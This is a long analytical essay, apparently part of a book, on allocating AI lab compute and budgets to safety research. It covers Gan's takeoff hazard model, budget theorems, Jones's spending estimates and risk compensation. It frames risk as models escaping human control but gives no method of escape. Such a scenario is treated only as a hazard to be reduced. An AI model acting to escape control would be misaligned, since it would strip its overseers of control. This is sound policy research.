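An AI laboratory can learn about safety in much less time than the years it takes to train an epidemiologist, but the research uses chips that would otherwise serve customers or make its models more capable. Gan's model of this choice includes most of the gains and losses from a transfer, including how knowledge gained now lowers later risk and what is lost by the programme that gives up the resources.

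### The model

The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can do all of a laboratory's programming and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. Gan measures capability, F, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The shares of computing power that go to capability research, safety research and customers are r, s and c, which start at 50%, 5% and 45%. At these starting shares, which Gan calls full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Total computing power, K, doubles every six months.

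Capability rises each month by

pace = φ(F) × √(r × K)

where φ(F) is the productivity of research done with models of capability F. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period, because better models help to build their successors. The square root means that halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was. Completion then comes at 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each level.

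Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, Q, which grows each month by

σ × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

Here σ is the productivity of safety research, about 0.086. The first term in the brackets is what the laboratory learns without dedicated computing power, for example by studying models already in use. The second term grows with the safety share, but with diminishing returns, so tripling the share from 5% to 15% speeds up learning by only 37%.

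Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × pace) × e^(−Q)

*State hazard*, h, builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, since each month gives it more chances to escape control. *Step hazard*, k, builds up with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. A slower laboratory takes the same steps but spends more months at each capability level. Knowledge, Q, reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Raising Q by 0.69 halves them and takes about eight months at the full-speed safety share.

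The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. As in the growth models, the probability of avoiding it is S = e⁻ˣ, where X is the cumulative hazard. At full speed the probability of catastrophe is 75%, so X is 1.39. Half of this is state hazard, and three-quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability scale, which the laboratory crosses in the last three months.

Customers value better models and more computing power, but quadrupling their computing power only doubles the value of the service. A regulator chooses the shares that minimise X, subject to two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received from services during the takeoff period at full speed, or about two months' worth. Gan calls the second limit the *service budget*. If the regulator takes computing power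 only from customers and then holds the shares constant, it can raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8% within this budget, while customers' share falls to 35.2%.

### Which programme should give up the chips

Suppose the regulator has reached that allocation and wants to give safety one more percentage point. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of capability research unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays completion by 0.11 months, or about three days. This delay gives knowledge slightly longer to build up before the laboratory reaches each dangerous level, but the laboratory also spends slightly longer at that level.

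The additional safety research lowers X by 0.033 whether the computing power comes from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research also gives more time for learning, which lowers X by a further 0.010, and lengthens exposure, which raises X by 0.002. The total cut is then 0.041, 25% more than when the computing power comes from customers. The point adds about 1.7 percentage points to the survival probability S if it comes from capability research and 1.4 if it comes from customers.

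The regulator also has to count the services customers lose with each transfer. Slowing capability research means better models reach them later. It also delays the finished system, which may be a much larger loss, because on completion the laboratory no longer needs half its chips for capability research. Gan considers two possibilities. Under *full redeployment*, customers can use all the freed chips at once, so their share rises to 95%. Under *no redeployment*, they can use only the 45% they had when capability research ran at full speed.

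His index of services totals 31.3 units over the takeoff period at full speed. One more percentage point for safety has these effects:

| Source of the point | Cut in cumulative hazard | Services lost | Hazard cut per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, full redeployment | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, no redeployment | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

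Capability research is therefore the more effective source per point of computing power in both cases, but it is more cost-effective only if customers have little use for the freed chips. The two sources are equally cost-effective when customers could use 63.5% of the laboratory's computing power after completion. The next point should come from customers above this *funding threshold* and from capability research below it.

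An inconsistent comparison can make delay look much better than it is. Suppose an analyst assumes that customers go back to 45% of the chips after completion, even though they could use more. A laboratory that nearly stops capability research just before completion and gives customers 93% of the chips then serves them better than one that has finished, so delay appears to benefit customers. Under this assumption, the best rule that changes the shares once lowers the probability of catastrophe to 38.6%, compared with 52.1% for the same kind of rule under full redeployment. Gan calls the gain spurious because it comes from assuming that usable chips sit idle after completion.

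### When safety research teaches little

The 25% advantage of taking chips from capability research depends on how much the laboratory learns in the extra time. If safety research is unproductive, a few more days add little knowledge before each level, but the laboratory still spends longer at that level. That time is also more dangerous than before, because the laboratory has built up less protective knowledge.

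At a tenth of the baseline productivity, moving one point from capability research to safety saves 0.0056 of cumulative hazard by allowing more time for learning but adds 0.0090 through longer exposure, so taking the point from customers cuts hazard more. Above 16.3% of baseline productivity, taking it from capability research cuts hazard more. If the laboratory learned nothing, moving chips from capability research to safety would raise the risk, since it would only lengthen exposure to the hazard. If all the hazard were step hazard, slowing down could not raise it.

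The same reversal affects where the chips should come from. If safety research is a tenth as productive as in the baseline, the funding threshold falls to 38.2%, so the chips should come from customers even with no redeployment. Within this model, someone who thinks safety research achieves very little therefore has a reason not to slow capability research.

### When to do the safety research

New knowledge reduces only the hazard still ahead, so a small addition to Q lowers X by that addition multiplied by the remaining hazard. Suppose a discovery halves all later hazard. If the laboratory makes it on the first day, X falls from 1.39 to 0.69 and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 50%. If the laboratory makes it at the middle of the capability scale, a quarter of the hazard has already passed, and the probability falls only to 58%. If the laboratory makes it on the last day,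 the probability stays at 75%.

Safety research also takes less service away from customers if it is done early. A 10% share of the chips serves customers far less well in the first month than in the eighteenth, when the laboratory has eight times as many chips and better models to run on them. Gan proves that, under his baseline assumptions, the best plan lowers the ratio of safety's share to customers' share by at least 10% a month whenever both are free to vary.

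He then compares a plan that keeps safety research's share of the chips constant with one that can change the shares at eleven points along the capability scale. Both plans take chips only from customers and use the same service budget. The second plan starts with more than a third of the chips in safety research and returns to 5% by the middle of the scale, about 15 months in.

| Plan | Probability of catastrophe, higher-risk case | Probability of catastrophe, lower-risk case |
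|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Constant safety share of 14.8% | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Safety research concentrated early | 51.0% | 13.8% |

The constant plan removes 38% of the cumulative hazard and the early plan removes 49%, whatever the starting risk. In the higher-risk case, the better timing lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points. Letting the early plan also take chips from capability research lowers it by only 0.9 points more with no redeployment, and by almost nothing more with full redeployment. At this budget, the regulator therefore gains much more from good timing than from finding the best source of chips.

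Aschenbrenner's growth model favours doing more of the safety work later, partly because extra consumption loses value as people get richer. By contrast, Gan's service budget weights a unit of service equally at every date. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, and that the laboratory learns no more from a 5% safety share when it has eight times as many chips.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, also favours later effort in *How to pace the US frontier*, although its proposals there are mainly about when to slow capability research. It argues that time matters most near the end, because the danger is greater and smarter AI systems can help with the safety work. In Gan's model, by contrast, any cuts to capability research come mostly at the start. An early delay gives knowledge longer to build up before every later level, and lengthens exposure only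 while models are still fairly safe.

Much of this disagreement is about whether better models make safety research more productive. In his baseline, Gan assumes that capability research becomes ten times as productive by the end while safety research becomes no more productive, which seems hard to justify if AI is doing both. According to his formula, safety productivity would have to rise more than 3.16-fold before the ratio of safety to customer computing could start rising, and even that might not be enough. He tests only up to a threefold rise. The case for an early start therefore looks fairly robust, but his tests do not cover the assumption that the AI Futures Project would be most likely to make.

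### A larger service budget

With a larger service budget, the regulator can take more chips from customers, but each additional chip uses more of the budget than the last, because customers value computing power more when they have less of it. The amount used per chip does not rise in the same way when the regulator gets chips by slowing capability research, so at some point that source uses less of the budget per chip.

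Under full redeployment, this happens when the service budget reaches 30.2%, at which point customers have only 22% of the chips. The funding threshold has by then risen from 63.5% to 95%, the most that customers could receive after completion. At a budget of 69.1%, taking chips only from customers would leave them with 4.3%. The best plan at that budget also cuts capability research and reduces the probability of catastrophe to 21.1%, compared with 30.0% if chips are taken only from customers.

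As with the foundation's programmes, a regulator that uses both sources should draw on each until giving up one more unit of services would reduce the hazard by the same amount whichever source is used.

### Choosing a plan before knowing how safety research works

A regulator might have to set the shares without knowing how productive safety research is. To test how much this matters, Gan lists 13 possible technologies. In some, safety research is less productive or its lessons apply less well to stronger models. In others, safety research also makes models more capable, or the danger continues after completion.

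Gan chooses one set of constant shares by *minimax regret*, which means picking the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of a plan under a given technology is the probability of catastrophe it leaves, minus the lowest probability the regulator could have achieved by knowing the technology in advance. This method doesn't require probabilities for the 13 technologies, but the plan must stay within the service budget and meet the deadline under every one. Gan searches 11,804 combinations of shares.

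At the 11.5% budget with full redeployment, the chosen plan gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. The plan's regret is zero to two decimal places in the ten technologies where safety research does not speed up capability. Its largest regret, 5.9 percentage points, comes from a technology where safety research speeds up capability. Customers lose less under the same plan in that case, so a regulator who knew this could have chosen more safety research within the budget. Finding out in advance whether this spillover exists would remove the whole regret, but finding out whether productivity is low would not reduce the maximum regret.

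A plan can have low regret and still leave catastrophe very likely. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chosen plan leaves a 96.75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 97.92% at full speed. Its regret is zero because no other constant plan on the list does better. Gan acknowledges that measuring regret in probabilities shrinks differences when catastrophe is nearly certain, and that measuring it in hazard could change the ranking. His result helps in choosing among constant shares, but it is no reason to think that learning about safety productivity is unimportant in general.

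### How much depends on the assumptions

The paper is a preprint by one economist, Gan, who used AI software to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. He says he checked all the output, and he also checked the calculations with independent numerical methods. Those checks can find errors in the calculations, but they can't show that the hazard functions describe any real laboratory.

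The most important numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which offers them "for the sake of example". They are an 18-month takeoff, a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed, and about a 40% chance if outside assessors limit each company's risk. To get a value for the productivity of safety research, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing. This assumption is not in the original example. If the pause left a risk of 30% instead, the early plan would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 43%, and if it left 50%, to 58%. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes, so no better figure is available.

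Gan varied many of his inputs and recalculated the funding threshold. In both redeployment cases, the chips should come from customers if the threshold is below 45% and from capability research if it is above 95%.

| Change to the baseline | Funding threshold | Which source is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on redeployment |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% | Depends on redeployment |
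| Starting risk of 25% | 63.5% | Depends on redeployment |
| State hazard continues in full after completion | 65.8% | Depends on redeployment |
| Capability research starts with 65% of chips | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Service value grows with the fourth root, not the square root | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated chips | 116.0% | Capability research |
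| Research pace proportional to computing power | 41.1% | Customers |
| Safety research a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |

A threshold above 100% means that capability research is cheaper however many chips customers could use.

The assumptions about hazard mostly affect how high the risk is, while those about the laboratory and its customers can change who should give up the chips. Some evidence on the laboratory and its customers comes from accounts that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of the year, down from 44% a year earlier. After allowing for free users, at least 66% went to training, research and internal use.

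Gan calculates that the chips should come from capability research in either redeployment case once its starting share exceeds 64%. Anthropic's figures suggest that its share may be above this level, but they include internal use and some safety research, so the true share could be lower. Gan also cites estimates of how customers respond to prices, which imply that the value of additional service falls faster than it does under the square root he assumes. This too favours taking chips from capability research, though customers may respond more strongly in the long run. On present evidence I expect capability research to be the better source at a laboratory like Anthropic, although Gan's main case gives the opposite answer.

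The finding that the source matters much less than the timing is fragile for the same reason. Under no redeployment, allowing the early plan to cut capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 8.5 percentage points, instead of 0.9, if that research starts with 65% of the chips.

The model also includes only one laboratory and represents a rival only as the 12-month deadline. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds competitors to the same model and finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

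The baseline assumes that the danger ends at completion, perhaps because a system still under human control can then help to make its successors safe. If state hazard continues at a quarter of its final rate and then declines as knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe is 95.6% at full speed and 84.7% under the minimax plan with full redeployment. If it continues at its full final rate, the probabilities are 99.98% and 99.25%, so the chance of survival is below 1% even with redeployment. The advice about which chips to move hardly changes.

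## When a larger budget can never lower the best attainable survival probability

A larger service budget can never leave the regulator in Gan's model worse off, because any plan that met the old cap on lost services also meets a higher one. The same is true of a foundation with more money, as long as it can still follow its old plan.

### The result and its proof

Write F(B) for the set of allocations that a board may choose with budget B. The best attainable survival probability, V(B), is the highest S that any allocation in F(B) achieves. Let B′ be a larger budget, and suppose that

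1. every allocation in F(B) is also in F(B′), and
2. each of those allocations gives the same S under both budgets.

Then V(B′) ≥ V(B).

Let v* be the best allocation under the smaller budget B, so that S(v*) = V(B). The board can still choose v* under the larger budget B′, and v* gives the same survival probability as before. The best allocation under B′ is at least as good as v*, so V(B′) ≥ S(v*) = V(B).

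The proof does not assume diminishing returns, independent risks or programmes that a board can partly fund. *Lagrangian slides*, a set of economics lecture notes, uses the same fact in reverse, that adding a constraint cannot increase the maximum. *A Gilmore-Gomory-Type Construction of Integer Programming Value Functions* (2020) lists the fact as a basic property of problems where quantities must be whole numbers.

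The result depends on three conditions. The first is *free disposal*, which means that the board can leave money unspent without causing harm. Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* likewise treats a consumer's wealth as an upper limit on her spending, since there is no reason to insist that she spend it all. The second is *no forced minimum spending*, because a larger budget that obliges the board to give some programme more could rule out the old allocation. The third is that the budget's size has no effect apart from what the board buys with it. Otherwise the old allocation might still be available but give a lower survival probability S.

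V rises strictly when the larger budget allows an allocation with a higher S than any the old budget allowed. If the board can spend money in any amount, V rises whenever a little more money for one programme would raise S. V can also rise because the larger budget makes a completely different set of programmes affordable.

### What one more unit is worth

The value of an extra unit of budget is V(B + 1) − V(B), the rise in survival probability when the board makes the best use of each budget. For very small units, the value per unit approaches the slope of V, which economists call the *shadow price* of the budget. The chapter *6.1.2 Optimization with an equality constraint* shows that this slope equals the Lagrange multiplier, provided the best allocation is not at the edge of what is possible and changes smoothly with the budget.

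The shadow price is the marginal effect on S of money for any funded programme when the budget is divided in the best way. This effect is the same for all of them. In the earlier example with a pandemic, a war and an eruption, S was 0.2535 at a budget of 1. Money for the pandemic raised S at a rate of 0.2535 × 0.40/0.65, or 0.156 per unit of budget, and the rate for war was the same. An extra tenth of a unit would therefore raise S by about 1.6 percentage points. The first money spent raised S at a rate of only 0.12. Under constant returns, an extra unit can raise S by more as the budget grows, because getting through the pandemic adds more to S when the world is also likely to get through the war.

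When a board must fund each programme completely or not at all, V rises in steps. An extra million may add nothing for years, until the total is enough to pay for something new.

### Programmes that cannot be divided

Suppose that the board can fund each of three programmes once or not at all, that their effects are additive, and that the risk of catastrophe is 30% before any spending.

| Programme | Cost | Cut in risk (points) | Points per unit of cost |
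|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 12 | 1.20 |
| M | 5 | 8 | 1.60 |
| N | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |

Suppose a board always funds the affordable programme with the largest effect first. With a budget of 9, it cannot afford L, so it funds M and then N, which cuts the risk by 15 points and brings S to 85%. With a budget of 10, it funds L, which uses all the money and cuts the risk by 12 points, bringing S to 82%. The extra unit of money therefore lowers S by 3 points under this rule, although the board could still have funded M and N and left the extra unit unspent.

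| Budget | Largest effect first | Cut (points) | Best choice | Cut (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | N | 7 | N | 7 |
| 5–8 | M | 8 | M | 8 |
| 9 | M and N | 15 | M and N | 15 |
| 10–13 | L | 12 | M and N | 15 |
| 14 | L and N | 19 | L and N | 19 |
| 15–18 | L and M | 20 | L and M | 20 |
| 19 | All three | 27 | All three | 27 |

The values in the last column never fall, as the theorem requires. The theorem does not cover the board's own choices, which get worse between budgets of 9 and 10 because the board ignores cost.

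Real institutions use rules like this. In *participatory budgeting*, residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until they reach the budget limit, according to *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020). *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) studies versions that go down the ranking and skip whatever the city can no longer afford. Both kinds of rule can rank projects without regard to cost. In a 2019 vote in the 16th arrondissement of Paris, the most expensive winning project, refurbishing a sports facility, cost €560,000 and got 775 votes. The cheapest, materials to build a board game at a school, cost €3,000 and got 670 votes.

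Ranking programmes by points per unit of cost prevents the drop. Suppose costs are whole numbers and one more unit of money lets the board fund a programme it used to skip. That programme must use all the money left at that stage. Any programmes it displaces ranked lower and cost less in total, so they provided fewer points.

The ranking can miss the best choice. At a budget of 14, the board would fund N and M, cutting the risk by 15 points, and could not then afford L, while L and N together would cut it by 19. The ranking can also do much worse. If one programme costs 1 and cuts the risk by 2 points, and another costs 10 and cuts it by 15, a board with 10 units would fund the first and then be unable to afford the second. A modified rule compares the programmes funded so far with the first one that no longer fits, and picks whichever cuts the risk more. *Packing a Knapsack of Unknown Capacity*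 (2013) relies on the known result that this rule always achieves at least half of the best attainable total.

These errors matter less when every programme is small compared with the budget. *Large W limit of the knapsack problem* (2021) reports that ranking by value per unit of cost then comes close to the optimum, since one poor choice rarely leaves too little money for the others. A foundation making two hundred small grants can probably rely on this ranking, but one choosing among three large programmes should compare all eight combinations.

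### A larger budget can cost a programme its funding

Now suppose that L cuts the risk by 16 points instead of 12. At a budget of 9, the best choice is still M and N, which together cut the risk by 15 points. At a budget of 10, the best choice is L alone. The larger budget raises V by 1 point, but M and N lose all their funding. The board would still be right to make the change, provided that its estimate of S includes any capacity lost when M and N close.

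Under the waterline rule, a larger budget increases the funding of every programme that already receives money, so no programme loses any. The same is true whenever returns diminish smoothly and the risks are independent.

Researchers who study participatory budgeting call the property that fails here *limit monotonicity*. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) defines it as the requirement that every funded project stays funded when the budget grows. *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) uses a weaker version, which leaves out cases where the extra unit makes a single project newly affordable, as it does with L. Several rules that maximise a measure of voters' satisfaction fail even this version. For example, suppose one programme costs 9 and cuts the risk by 15 points, while two others cost 5 each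 and cut it by 8 points each. The board should fund the first programme if its budget is 9, but switch to the other two if its budget is 10, because together they cut the risk by 16 points.

A board could promise never to drop a programme as its budget grows, but that promise can rule out much better choices. Peters and his co-authors imagine a city with 100 voters, all of whom want project B, which costs $200. One of them also wants project C, which costs $1. If the city has only $1 and must spend what it can, it funds C. If it must then keep C when its budget reaches $200, it has $199 left and cannot buy B, so 99 people get nothing. They conclude that any rule that makes full use of the budget and never drops a funded project must sometimes be severely inefficient.

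### How the conditions fail

Suppose that good projects can absorb $10 million and would cut the risk by 10 points. The only other project is a hurriedly built laboratory for storing dangerous pathogens, which would cost $1 million and add half a point of risk. If the board receives an eleventh million and may leave it unspent, it can still cut the risk by 10 points. If its charter requires it to spend everything it receives, it can cut the risk by only 9.5 points. A milder version of this is common in government, where a department may leave money unspent but risks a smaller budget the next year.

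The textbook chapter on equality constraints gives the example of a law that requires a firm to use equal amounts of two inputs. If the firm would like to use more of the second, then with the chapter's numbers, being allowed a small amount more would raise its profit by a third of that amount, so it would pay an inspector a bribe of up to that much. But if the firm wanted less of the second input, having to use more would lower its profit, and the multiplier would be negative. Likewise, the shadow price of a safety budget can be negative if the board has to spend exactly B, but not if B is only a limit.

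A forced minimum can do harm even when every programme is useful. Suppose the board's best programme cuts the risk by 1 point per million, so its $10 million cuts the risk by 10 points. A donor offers another $2 million on condition that at least $5 million of the total goes to the donor's favourite programme, which cuts the risk by 0.2 points per million. If the board accepts, it has at most $7 million for its best programme, and the risk falls by at most 8 points instead of 10. If the board can refuse the gift, V does not fall, because refusing leaves every old allocation available.

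A fixed share of a budget may also be tied to a harmful activity. Suppose a government funds pandemic preparedness but requires that a fifth of the budget go to experiments that make viruses more transmissible.

| Budget | Preparedness | Risk cut | Experiments | Risk added | Net cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6.0 points | 2 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 16 | 7.5 points | 4 | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |

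Preparedness has diminishing returns and the experiments do not, so doubling the budget leaves the world less safe if the experiments must get a fifth of the whole budget, even when some of it goes unspent. If they instead get a fifth of whatever the programme spends, V does not fall, because the board can spend 10, save the other 10 and still achieve a net cut of 4 points.

Sometimes nobody has imposed the share, because the harm comes with the work itself. The Australian Treasury's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) gives the example of better biological modelling, which can improve the design of both vaccines and pathogens. The theorem still covers a board that can stop funding such work before the harm outweighs the benefit.

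Saving the money is no help when the announcement of a budget does the damage. In the foundation's original example, it spent $6 million on detection and $4 million on launch safety, and S was 88.35%. Suppose that it announces a budget of $11 million. The health ministry concludes that pandemics are in good hands and closes a hospital reporting system that only the ministry can run, which lowers the chance of avoiding a pandemic catastrophe from 93% to 92%. If the best use of the extra million is launch safety, which rises from 95% to 95.2%, S is 0.92 × 0.952, or about 87.6%. If the foundation leaves the million in the bank, S is 87.4%. Every old allocation is still available, but each now gives a lower S than before. (How developers and rivals react to safety work is the subject of the next section.)

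In a similar case from economics, a trader gains by destroying some of her own goods. She has 20 apples and another trader has 10 oranges. If both bring everything to market, she ends up with 4 apples and 2 oranges. If she first throws away half her apples, the rest fetch a better price and she ends up with 5 of each. Throwing them away after trading would gain her nothing. Likewise, a foundation whose announcement frightens off the ministry would need a smaller budget, or a secret one, before the ministry decides.

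### When the extra money comes from another safeguard

Suppose instead that the ministry gives the foundation $1 million that would have added 0.30 points to S if spent on vaccine stockpiles. The foundation spends it on launch safety, which adds 0.19 points. The foundation's budget is larger, but S is 0.11 points lower than if the ministry had spent the money on stockpiles.

This is a transfer, because the total spent on protection has not changed. V(11) can be compared with V(10) only if everyone else's spending stays the same, but the stockpiles have lost exactly what the foundation gained. To apply the theorem to the whole world, B has to include both budgets, and their sum has not risen.

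Money moved from a concert hall to safety programmes would increase the total safety budget, so V could not fall. But people also value concerts, and the theorem is only about survival, so it cannot be used to decide how much of everything else a society should give up for a higher chance of survival.

### Jones's estimates for AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares the risk that AI kills everyone with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

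In his model, people give up some consumption over a period of years to reduce a risk that arrives once, at the end of the period. If they spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. More spending always lowers the risk, so the best attainable survival probability rises with the budget, and Jones asks when to stop spending.

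His baseline assumptions are:

| Assumption | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% |
| Fraction of the risk that money can remove | One half |
| Fraction of that removed by spending one whole year's GDP | One half |
| Value of a life | $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption |
| Time until the risk arrives | 10 years |
| Value given to future generations | None |

With these values the paper recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives recommendations from 5.9%, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also value one future generation. The recommendation can also fall when spending is more effective. If a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of half, it would fall to 12.5%, because reducing the risk would take less money.

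Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the assumptions from wide ranges, with an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and exactly zero in 33.1%. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of zeros fell to 12.8%. (The Australian Treasury lecture gives the figure of 8% as his baseline, but it is the average of the simulations.)

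In the simulations where the optimal amount to spend is zero, spending would still lower the risk of extinction, but by too little to justify the lost consumption. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, describes these as cases in which the risk is negligible or the efforts would be ineffective. Jones told him that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". According to the article, 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

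The working paper's formula uses inconsistent units. It measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of ten years of spending as if the spending lasted for one. The recommended spending, 15.8% of GDP for ten years, costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes two-thirds of the removable risk. By Jones's own estimate, people would pay only about 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of it.

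A direct calculation from the baseline assumptions also suggests that the recommendation is too high. Spending a year's GDP would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The first dollars achieve more than later ones, but even the first dollar brings a benefit of only about 42 cents once the model accounts for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger comes.

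Counting all the years of cost changes most of the paper's results. The best level of spending is then zero in eleven of the twelve cases that the paper tabulates, including the baseline. In the twelfth, which has one future generation, it falls from 29.5% to about 5% of GDP. The simulations use the same formula, so their average would fall too.

Jones's policy conclusion can still hold after this correction if the risk is higher than he assumes. With his other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. At his baseline of 1%, people who care only about themselves should spend nothing, although spending would still make them safer.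 The abstract of Jones's published version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, still includes the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

A result from information security provides an independent check. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The limit also holds for the curve Jones uses. At his baseline, the expected loss from the removable risk is about 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the limit is about 0.23 of a year's GDP. The original recommendation is almost seven times that. The corrected figure for a 5% risk is 0.83 of a year's GDP, below its limit of about 1.1.

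In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is as low as the sceptic Yann LeCun believes. But they assume that the payment removes the risk completely. Their figure is therefore the most that people should pay for a perfect remedy, and actual programmes would justify less.

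Whether money is worth spending also depends on what else it could do. When Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised Jones's paper in a forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a commenter objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, 2,000 times less than the $10 million US agencies are willing to spend to save one. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was writing for governments, which already use the $10 million figure to judge their own policies. That figure is a reasonable test if a government pays for AI safety by cutting private consumption. But if it cuts the budget for bed nets instead, the test must also count the people the nets would have protected.

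## When others respond to safety work

When the foundation announced a larger budget, a health ministry closed its reporting system and survival fell. People who create danger can also respond to safety work, often by taking more risk, which economists call *risk compensation*. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum essay, cites Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

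Safety work therefore has a *direct effect* on risk, which is the change if everyone behaves as before, and an *induced effect*, which is the further change that comes from people behaving differently in response. A laboratory test of a new safeguard measures only the direct effect, because nobody has yet had time to respond to it.

### A developer who responds

Suppose a developer chooses how capable to make a system, c, and gains c from it. The probability that the system causes a catastrophe is

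R = c²/(2z)

where z is the quality of safety knowledge. The developer counts a catastrophe as a loss of D, and so maximises

c − D × c²/(2z)

One more unit of capability gives the developer a benefit of 1 and adds Dc/z of expected harm. The developer stops adding capability when these are equal, at c = z/D. Substituting this into the formula for risk gives R = z/(2D²), which increases with z, so better safety knowledge makes a catastrophe more likely.

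With D = 2, the numbers are:

| Case | Safety knowledge | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 1 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| After it, capability unchanged | 2 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| After it, developer responds | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| After it, capability capped at 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.25% |

The direct effect lowers risk by 6.25 percentage points, and the induced effect raises it by 18.75. Doubling z halves the danger that each unit of capability adds at any given level, so the developer doubles c. Risk grows with the square of c, so doubling c quadruples the risk.

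A cap that keeps c at its old level restores the halving. Before the research, the cap would achieve nothing, because the developer has already chosen 0.5. A board that assessed the two programmes separately would therefore find the cap useless and the research harmful, although together they cut the risk by 6.25 points. Doubling the developer's loss from a catastrophe to 4, for example through liability, has the same effect as the cap, since the developer then chooses 2/4 = 0.5.

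The developer's payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 when it responds freely. If c and D covered everyone's gains and losses, society would also prefer the riskier outcome, much as people accept some danger in order to travel. A board that judges only by S would still object, as would anyone who thinks developers count too little of the harm they could do to others.

### What limits the offset

In this example the response outweighs the direct effect, but that depends on what the developer stands to lose and how much it gains from further capability. *Notes on risk compensation* explores both with a slightly different model. A laboratory's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and c + k otherwise, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. If the chance of survival is e^(−c/z), the laboratory maximises

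e^(−c/z) × (c + k)

One more unit of capability raises the second factor by a proportion 1/(c + k) and lowers the first by a proportion 1/z. The laboratory stops where these are equal, at c = z − k, and the chance of survival is e^−(1 − k/z). If k is zero, this chance is about 37%, however good the safety work is. If k is positive, better safety work lowers survival, because a laboratory that would have deployed nothing before now finds deployment worth the risk. If k is negative, so that the laboratory considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe, better safety work raises survival, though never above 37%.

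These results assume that the laboratory can always gain more by raising capability further. The last column below shows the results for k = 1 if capability cannot exceed 3.

| Safety knowledge | Survival, no limit on capability | Survival, capability at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

Once the laboratory reaches the limit, it cannot offset further safety work. The essay suggests that aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was common, further safety work saved many lives, because flying more recklessly would gain passengers only a few minutes. In motor racing, by contrast, driving slightly faster can win, and studies of the American NASCAR series have found large offsets.

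The size of the offset for AI therefore depends on how much developers are holding back. One commenter on the essay doubted that they were holding back much, in which case safety work has its full effect. The essay's author thought the commenter was probably right at the time, but that there was a good chance this would change as systems became more dangerous. The commenter also argued that much technical safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which could restrain the one developer who underestimates them and would otherwise go ahead alone.

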